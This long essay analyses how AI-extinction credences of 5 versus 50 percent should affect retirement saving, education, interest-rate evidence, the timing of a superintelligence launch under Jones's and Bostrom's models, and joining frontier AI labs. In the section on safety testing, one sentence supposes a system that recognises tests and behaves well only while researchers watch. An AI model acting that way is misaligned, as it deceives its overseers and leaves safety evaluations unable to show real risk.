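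The last row describes someone like Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He still has the 401(k), a workplace pension account, that he opened at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for about ten years. His decision fits the model, because an even chance of catastrophe in ten years means a 75 percent risk over twenty if the yearly risk stays the same.

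Small changes to the assumptions would reverse this conclusion. If the danger ended after ten years, his chance of reaching retirement would be close to 50 percent and he should save about a fifth of his income. Many American employers also match what their staff pay in. A dollar-for-dollar match doubles the return and raises the threshold to about 78 percent, so someone who puts the ten-year risk at 50 percent should save a little.

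Some retirement savings can be withdrawn early. Americans can take their own contributions out of a Roth IRA, which holds money they have already paid tax on, at any time. Someone who expects to know much more about AI risk in five years can save until then and spend the money if the outlook is worse.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked this of readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect superintelligence soon. Both people who replied argued against stopping. One pointed out that a person with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20 percent chance of surviving, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

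### When AI goes well

Savings may turn out not to be useful even if the risk of catastrophe is low. Fortune (2026) quotes Elon Musk telling people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots will have ended scarcity and "it won't matter". To allow for this in the two-period model without a pension, *q* has to be the chance of surviving into a world where savings still make a difference. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent but expects Musk to be right in 62 percent of the futures they survive. They should save 26 percent, the same as someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and thinks savings will always matter.

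AI could also end paid work without making everyone rich, which is a reason to save more. Suppose someone expects to work for 30 years and be retired for 15. Without interest or state support, they need to save a third of their income to keep their spending constant. If they lose their job to AI after 10 years and live on savings for the other 35, they need to save 78 percent. One of the people who answered Annapurna similarly argued that anyone who expects a "permanent underclass" of people without capital should try to stay out of it, and that spending their savings would make that harder.

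Money might even be worth more than usual in a very good future. *Personal AI Planning* asks whether readers will live until medicine can greatly extend their lives, and whether they'll be able to afford the treatment. Its author thinks these questions are a reason to put more effort into health and money, but admits to not doing so.

When thinking about retirement, the public seems to worry more about jobs than about extinction. *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, by Cameron, cites an October 2026 report by the pension company TIAA in which 40 percent of respondents, and 51 percent of Gen Z, called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. It also cites a survey in which Gen Z had started building wealth at 19 on average, compared with 25 for millennials. This is weak evidence that young people save more readily, because the Gen Z average can't yet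 include people who will start at 30.

### Children and education

Some people in the field have argued against letting AI change a life plan at all. One writer, who would like to have a child, began with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI this century, which Ord said could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The writer divided it by five to get 2 percent, because detailed predictions about the distant future usually miss something important. The writer compared this with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1 percent), of an opioid overdose (1.5 percent) and of cancer (14 percent). Sensible parents know that their child might die of an overdose, and have children anyway. The writer advised wearing a seatbelt and putting a little money in a 401(k).

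A reader replied that the title had led them to expect an argument that even a substantial risk shouldn't change people's plans much. Instead, the writer had argued that the risk was small. This is a fair description, and an argument that depends on the risk being small offers little to someone who still puts it at 50 percent after considering how often forecasts fail. Dividing by five also isn't the same as deferring to other people, since many informed people give estimates well above 2 percent.

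A child born today would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching 18 without an AI catastrophe at a credence of 5 percent, and a 54 percent chance at a credence of 50 percent. Whether 54 percent is too low depends on whether the parents think a short, happy life is worth starting, which they can't learn from better forecasts. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother who stopped suddenly on her way home from her children's school after reading warnings from AI insiders. A fright like that doesn't necessarily change anyone's plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks people who live as if the risk didn't exist give up something, but at least avoid ruining their finances or missing out on the important things in life.

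The effect on education is easier to calculate. A student who would otherwise have 40 years of higher pay after graduating can expect about 38 at a credence of 5 percent and 22 at 50 percent. There is good evidence that people invest less in education when they expect shorter lives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a study of Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on schooling.

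Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a danger that threatens everyone at once. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29 percent. Russett and Slemrod surveyed Americans in 1990 for *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992) and found that those who feared war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for income and other differences. The war didn't come, and people who had saved less because they expected it had less money for old age.

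Slemrod also compared twenty rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, private saving was 4.1 points lower. Fear alone can't explain a difference this large. If only the extra 10 percent of people saved less, each would have to cut their saving by about 41 percent of their income, and few people save that much.

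### Interest rates as evidence

If enough people saved less because they expected to die, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. The same would happen if people expected to become rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether it goes well or badly. In its simplest form, the relationship is

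*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* is people's willingness to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 percent. A yearly risk of extinction adds directly to *ρ*, so a 5 percent risk over 20 years raises the rate by 0.26 points and a 50 percent risk raises it by 3.5.

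When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026 the rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin told the Mercatus Center that it was still within historical norms. If the formula is right, investors can't have given extinction within 20 years a 50 percent chance, because that alone would have added more than 2.75 points to the rate. They could easily have given it a 5 percent chance, which would have added only about a quarter of a point, and many other things move interest rates by that much.

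Someone deciding how much to defer could count this as another opinion, but it isn't clear how much weight it deserves. One critic doubted that people who expect doomsday would borrow and spend. A card player who is losing does best to assume that the remaining cards could still save the game, and people may plan their lives the same way. Parents who want to leave money to their children may also keep saving when they expect to die soon, although that motive disappears if they expect their children to die too.

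Other objections concern growth. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of life, they may prefer to save their money until those goods exist. Uncertainty can also lower rates by making people save as a precaution. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall almost to zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In models of this kind, owners of risky assets can gain so much that the people who rely on safe bonds expect less for themselves.

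The movement of bond yields around the release of new AI models is hard to reconcile with the original argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

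In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, the average fall could mean that investors lowered their yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty lasting reductions of that size would total 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9 percent. That is close to the 3.5 percent implied by a 50 percent risk over 20 years, and it is hard to believe given how low rates were in January 2023.

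Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In their account, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower return. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell after releases of models whose weights were kept private, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. The safer-bonds account doesn't obviously explain this difference.

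## Whether to build superintelligence, and how long to wait

Savers take the arrival of advanced AI as given, but a powerful government, or several acting together, might be able to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, and when. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could kill everyone, but it could also make people much richer and cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. A tenfold difference in the estimated risk often doesn't change the decision, because it also depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk and on whose lives count.

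### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction faster economic growth would justify. In his simplest model, a planner can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. The planner should keep it running as long as

*δ v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and average consumption is around $40,000. If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, the planner should switch it on only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent.

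Spread over 20 years, as in the retirement example, the two credences work out to yearly risks of about 0.26 and 3.5 percent. The threshold falls between them, so a planner whose credence is 50 percent should never switch the AI on.

How long a planner at 5 percent should run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones measures this with a number called *γ*, which is higher when the value falls faster. It is 1 in the retirement model and 2 in Jones's model of government spending. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from growth, so at some point another year of growth stops being worth the risk. For this planner, that happens after about 17 years if *γ* is 2 and after 9 years if it is 3.

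Jones's examples use yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he says he made up. At 1 percent, a planner with *γ* = 1 should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With *γ* = 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner should never start, whatever *γ* is.

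Poorer people have more to gain from growth. If *γ* is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 years of that person's consumption. They should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, so they should want the AI switched on at either credence, but only for about a year if the credence is 50 percent.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's fuller model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. "Yes" means the planner should adopt AI at both a 5 and a 50 percent risk, "no" means at neither, and "split" means only at 5 percent.

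| What AI brings if it goes well | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35 percent (split) | 4.9 percent (no) | 1.9 percent (no) |
| The same growth and half the death rate | 57 percent (yes) | 29 percent (split) | 26.5 percent (split) |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93 percent (yes) | 7.1 percent (split) | 2.6 percent (no) |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95 percent (yes) | 30 percent (split) | 27 percent (split) |

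The two credences lead to different decisions in half of these cases.

Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent when *γ* is 2, because there is then a limit to how good money can make a life. On Jones's scale, a year of life in America today is worth 6 and a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent, if people would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting the future, so the limit is 7.1 percent.

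Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. In the model, the weight on future years shrinks by 2 percent a year, half because people die and half because the planner discounts the future. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more and justifies a 25 percent risk even if nobody gets richer. The decision depends heavily on whether advanced AI would produce much better medicine. If *γ* is 2 or 3 and AI brings only faster growth, a planner undecided between risk estimates of 5 and 50 percent can reject AI without working out how much to defer.

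*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by letting the planner make AI safer by waiting. In Houlden's example, AI would bring growth of 30 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and a six-month pause for safety work would lower that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause does more good than harm only if the value of extra wealth falls slowly as people get richer, and either the pause achieves the larger reduction or the planner gives a lot of weight to the future. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent. A planner who isn't sure which assumptions are right may therefore want to pause.

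Houlden also models an economy that grows by 2 percent a year without AI, which makes the risk less attractive. In one case, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. His calculations of the best length of pause are less reliable. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and correcting it revealed more cases in which pausing is best.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

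*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The main benefit it considers is longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive now would still be in danger if superintelligence were never built. The paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

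Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

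(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 97.1 percent.

Under these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both launch. A launch raises life expectancy if success would leave people with more than 42 years at a 5 percent risk, or more than 80 years at a 50 percent risk. The two would disagree only if the benefit were much smaller. If new medicine added only 20 years to the present 40, for example, launching would raise life expectancy only at a risk below 33 percent, and the decision would depend on how much to defer.

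Average life expectancy also doesn't show who benefits. One reader worried that only billionaires would get the treatments. If 3 percent of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average after a successful launch would be 81 years. Launching at a 50 percent risk would then slightly raise average life expectancy, although 97 percent of people would be accepting an even chance of death with no chance of a longer life.

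### How fast safety work lowers the risk

The choice is rarely between now and never. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, waiting saves some people from a catastrophe while others die of old age and disease. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by the same proportion every year. Launching becomes the best choice once the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k* + *d*).

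Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *d* is the rate at which people discount future years. The rate of safety progress is *k*, which equals −ln(1 − *s*) if the risk falls by a fraction *s* each year. Faster progress lowers the threshold because another year of waiting reduces the risk more.

The table gives the threshold without discounting and the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

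| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at once below | Wait at 5 percent | Wait at 50 percent | Wait at 5 percent, discounting by 3 percent | Wait at 50 percent, discounting by 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None | Forever |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | None | 29.1 years |
| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | None | 9.4 years | None | 11.3 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 6.8 months | 3.9 years | 7.5 months | 3.9 years |
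| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 8.2 months | 1.7 years | 8.2 months | 1.7 years |

A reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in one of the published waiting times. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, but the answer should be about 31.4. The mistake is still in version 1.0, but it doesn't affect the waiting times for risks of 5 and 50 percent.

Without discounting, the two credences lead to different decisions about whether to launch today if safety work lowers the risk by between 2.3 and 37 percent a year. Below that range, both lead to launching today, and above it, both lead to waiting, though for different lengths of time. Bostrom assumes rates of progress instead of estimating them, and plausible guesses could easily fall anywhere in this range.

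Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent because the problem is very hard will probably also expect slow progress. If they expect the risk to fall by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at once. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects it to halve every year should wait nearly seven months. The more pessimistic person launches first because they expect waiting to reduce the risk so little.

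Discounting future years reverses that advice. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while the present life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, which isn't enough to justify a 50 percent chance of death. If safety work makes no progress, launching is worthwhile only if the chance of death is below 44 percent, so someone who estimates it at 5 percent should launch at once and someone who estimates it at 50 percent should never launch.

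Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent would, if they are right, lose only about a tenth of the value of their remaining life by launching. If the risk is actually 5 percent, they would lose about two fifths of the value they could have had by refusing to launch. Someone unsure which estimate is right should therefore launch unless they give the 50 percent estimate a weight of at least 87 percent.

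Bostrom also considers how good life would be after a launch. If it were twice as good as life today, a person who puts the risk at 50 percent and discounts the future should launch even without any safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, they should still wait, but for 6.7 years instead of 11.3.

He then allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. With a typical estimate of this reluctance from health research, the wait for someone who puts the risk at 50 percent rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should still launch at once.

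### What the wrong waiting time costs

Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year and nobody discounts the future. If the correct estimate of the initial risk is 50 percent but people act on 5 percent, they launch at once and can expect 700 years of life instead of 910, a loss of 210 years. If the correct estimate is 5 percent but they act on 50 percent, they wait 9.4 years and can expect 1,095 years instead of 1,330, a similar loss of 235 years.

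If the risk halves every year, launching too early is much worse than launching too late. People who wait less than seven months when the 50 percent estimate is right lose about 320 expected years. People who wait nearly four years when the 5 percent estimate is right lose about 65, because few of them die in the meantime.

People who give the two estimates equal weight should average the probabilities here, because the expected years from any launch date fall linearly as the risk rises. The average is 27.5 percent, which makes the best wait 3.7 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 3 years if it halves every year. Averaging the odds instead gives 18.7 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that is just above the threshold for waiting, so people who used it would launch within about a week.

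The best launch date also depends on age. Suppose an 80-year-old with 8 years left and a 20-year-old with 60 both put the risk at 50 percent and expect it to fall by 10 percent a year. If each thinks only of their own life expectancy, the 80-year-old should want to launch at once and the 20-year-old should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom thinks these differences favour an earlier launch if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, since they are often old or ill and have less to lose.

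### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the system they are worried about. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes very fast progress for the first few months after AGI becomes available, fairly fast progress for another year, and slower progress after that. The modeled risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years.

If AGI is available today and later safety progress is slow, the best pause before launching it is 3.6 months for someone who initially puts the risk at 5 percent and 1.3 years for someone who puts it at 50 percent. Both should wait through some of the early period, but not much longer. The answer is the same if AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then.

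If people can also speed up development, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause. In the same five-year scenario, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should launch 4.7 years earlier than otherwise, and someone who puts it at 50 percent should launch 3.7 years earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress he assumes. If safety work before AGI lowers the risk by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the person at 50 percent should bring the launch forward by only 11 months.

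The pause also has to be possible. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals. That may be enough for a pause of 3.6 months but not 1.3 years, so someone whose risk estimate is 50 percent depends much more on competitors agreeing to stop too. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

Testing could make the initial disagreement matter less. In another version of the model, at first nobody knows how risky the system is. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If AGI is available today, the first three tests take about 20 months. A system with a 5 percent initial risk has a 91 percent chance of passing all three, compared with 30 percent for a system with a 50 percent initial risk.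 Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would be 75 percent confident in the lower one after three passes.

With the best use of these tests, the average wait is 1.7 years if the true initial risk is 5 percent and 4.9 years if it is 50 percent. People can disagree about the probability beforehand as long as they agree to act on the results. The results would be much less informative if a system could recognise a test and behave well only while researchers were watching.

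### What the calculation leaves out

Many readers objected to counting only the welfare of people alive now. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a better one, so it is worth knowing what follows from it. He also said concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the calculation, but had left that for an analysis of existential risk.

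Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this gap made the paper misleading. He imagined asking politicians about a world in which everybody became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily. He was confident that almost all of them would call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die any sooner. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

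Bostrom answered that governments care much less about the distant future than Habryka suggested. They spend far more on the present population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. This is a fair point about budgets, but it doesn't show that people would accept extinction in exchange for longer lives.

People would wait longer if they cared even modestly about future generations. The reader who found the mistake in the table calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live for 1,008 more years, down from 1,120. The wait is at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic table.

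The same reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

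Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The reader pointed out that the objection also applied to the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent.

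Jones's model has the same feature. He acknowledged that it does not distinguish between losing a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and that people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than his figures suggest. Both models are therefore a better guide to how a selfish person should choose than to how humanity should.

The reader also objected, less convincingly, that if the model gives a three-year wait now, it will give another three-year wait next year, so the launch will never come. This doesn't happen if safety work keeps lowering the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and expects safety work to cut it by 10 percent a year should wait 9.4 years, until it reaches the launch threshold of 18.6 percent. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the threshold is the same, so the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

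Delay could still go on forever for other reasons. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If people care much more about a danger today than about the same danger next year, they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

More broadly, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would supposedly be good for them. He doubts that ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

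Häggström also thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom avoid responsibility for advice that powerful people may follow. He worries in particular that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei to go faster. Bostrom expected readers to quote it out of context. He said in the discussion that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, and that a surgical patient also needs to know the odds before deciding. The patient does need to know them, but risks only their own life. A vote would give people a say, though each voter would still need to decide which probability to believe.

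Others objected that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of living longer. He does calculate the effect of death rates falling before the launch, and says the best launch date could then be much later. If researchers were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most people would live to see the launch. But he never estimates how likely such a slowdown is. Asked about freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, he said the method might already work but hardly anyone uses it.

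### Counting future generations

Bostrom is better known for the opposite emphasis. He sums up his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. This is because even a long delay is short compared with the future it could protect. Suppose humanity could have a billion good years. Starting them a year late would lose a billionth of their value, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

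A long delay has another cost, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this danger against the risk from superintelligence. If *h* is the yearly chance that something else ends humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the chance of survival is highest when people launch once the risk has fallen to

*p** = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

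The formula for humanity is almost the same as the one for people now alive. It replaces a living person's 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year of waiting with humanity's chance of going extinct in that year, which might be 0.1 percent. With 10 percent safety progress a year, this lowers the threshold from 18.6 percent to 0.9 percent.

The table uses that rate of progress and no discounting.

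| What people care about | Wait at 5 percent | Risk at launch | Wait at 50 percent | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own life expectancy | None | 5 percent | 9.4 years | 18.6 percent |
| The same, but they would give up a tenth of it for posterity | 5 years | 2.9 percent | 20 years | 6.3 percent |
| Humanity's survival | 16 years | 0.9 percent | 38 years | 0.9 percent |

Someone who cares only about people alive now has to decide how much to defer before they can know whether to launch today. Someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait at least 16 years at either credence, and can use that time to learn which estimate is closer to the truth. If they still don't know after 16 years, they should lean toward waiting, because launching then if 50 percent was right lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 6 percentage points, while waiting the full 38 years if 5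 percent was right lowers it by about 1 point.

The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. If safety work achieves nothing and other dangers never go away, waiting only adds to the total risk, so launching at once is the best choice under the formula at both 5 and 50 percent. Bostrom also cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances, because richer societies spend more on safety.

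Jones finds another exception when he gives the future much more weight and AI halves the death rate. His planner should then accept a risk of about 91 percent, even if *γ* is 3. Longer lives make the population permanently larger or faster-growing, and a planner who barely discounts the future puts enormous value on that. But his planner has to choose between AI now and no AI ever. If people could build the same AI more safely in 50 years, later generations would still get the longer lives, and nearly all of the case for accepting such a risk would disappear.

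One of Bostrom's defenders argued that people who would slow AI down even if the risk were low usually rely on the impersonal view. He found that view unacceptable because it includes more than 10²³ possible future people, so the billions now alive hardly count. He thought the AI safety community avoided facing the harm that a delay in medical progress would do to those living people and their families.

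His challenge is strongest when the estimated risk is 5 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, someone with that estimate who cares only about living people, and expects the risk to fall by 10 percent a year, has no reason to wait. To defend a ten-year delay, they would have to give weight to future generations or show that safety research is reducing the risk much faster. At an estimate of 50 percent, the same rate of progress justifies waiting more than nine years for the sake of people already alive.

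## Joining or running a company that builds frontier AI

Competing companies are building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and no government has yet decided when superintelligence should arrive. Some of the people building it think it could well kill everyone. Other people who estimate a similar risk refuse to take part.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he accused both companies of racing irresponsibly toward superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and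 said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

High estimates are common among the people in charge. Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, at around 20. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, as saying that more senior people at AI developers tend to be more concerned. This is one insider's impression, but it counts against the idea that people build AI only because they think it is safe.

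Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says humanity is handling AI about as badly as it could. According to the site's summary, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that things go well if humanity stays reckless. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he says he isn't a neutral party.

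### What one person's presence changes

Karnofsky's case for joining depends on what would happen if everyone who shares his fears left AI development at once. He expects that progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace, but thinks slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

He thinks a leading company can make safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and put pressure on them by attracting staff who want to work somewhere responsible. It can also tell the world how the most capable models behave. His evidence is mixed. Techniques such as training models on human feedback have spread throughout the industry, but he concedes that some people see them as commercial improvements that did little for safety.

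The decision to join or run a frontier AI company may not depend on the size of the risk. Suppose one safety researcher at a company reduces the risk by 30 millionths of its size, and one researcher who makes the models more capable increases it by 20 millionths. If the risk is 5 percent, the safety researcher averts 1.5 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of doom) and the capabilities researcher causes 1. If the risk is 50 percent, those figures are 15 and 10. The higher risk makes both effects larger but doesn't change which job is helpful and which is harmful.

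Joining can have the opposite effect, depending on how the company would otherwise fill the job. Karnofsky has noticed that when safety staff leave, companies tend to replace them with capabilities researchers. A new safety researcher may therefore free somebody else to work on capabilities. With the figures above, and if both people are equally good at safety work, joining does harm on average when the chance that the company would otherwise have moved a capabilities researcher into the job is above 60 percent. A candidate would learn more by asking how the company fills its safety jobs than by refining an estimate of the risk.

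Someone choosing between companies might do more good at a careless one, where even a few people could get it to adopt easy precautions. Karnofsky accepts this, but suggests that eight or nine out of ten talented safety-minded people should go to the most responsible company they can find. If most of them went to the least responsible companies, being responsible would no longer help a company recruit.

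The risk matters again when the job has benefits or costs unrelated to safety. A person with a good alternative career faces the same kind of threshold as the donor who could save 150 lives. The risk also matters to someone who joins to bring the benefits of AI sooner. In the earlier speed-up example, that work is worth doing if the risk is 5 percent and harmful if it is 50 percent.

### The case for leaving

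According to The Next Web, Coxon argues that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the competitive pressure they face, though he doesn't claim it is fake. He says researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, an objection that would stand even if his leaving had no effect on the risk.

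He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its technology. This is good evidence that he is sincere but little evidence that resigning helps, since a large company can usually replace one researcher.

A resignation probably does more through publicity. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. Few people who resign will get that much attention, and he got it partly because he had worked at both companies. Someone who had refused to join would have had less to tell.

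There is also a moral argument against joining, which Karnofsky compares to the argument against littering. One person's litter hardly matters, but the world would be better if everyone who thought that way stopped dropping it. He agrees with the principle but doesn't think it applies to AI, because his own decision to leave would tell him almost nothing about what most other developers will do. He thinks they either don't believe in the risk or don't mind it, and would be pleased to have one fewer competitor.

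His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the argument had been stronger around 2019, when there were few developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have slowed progress more then, but he thought the extra time would have been less useful because researchers didn't yet have capable models to study.

### When a company should race

A company's leaders can't ignore the size of the risk so easily. Suppose a company can race to build superintelligence or let a more careful rival win. Winning is worth 1 if no catastrophe follows. The rival's victory is worth 0.7, perhaps because the company trusts its own plans for the technology more, and carries 40 percent of the risk. If *p* is the risk when the company races, the two options score

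racing: 1 − *p*

letting the rival win: 0.7 × (1 − 0.4*p*).

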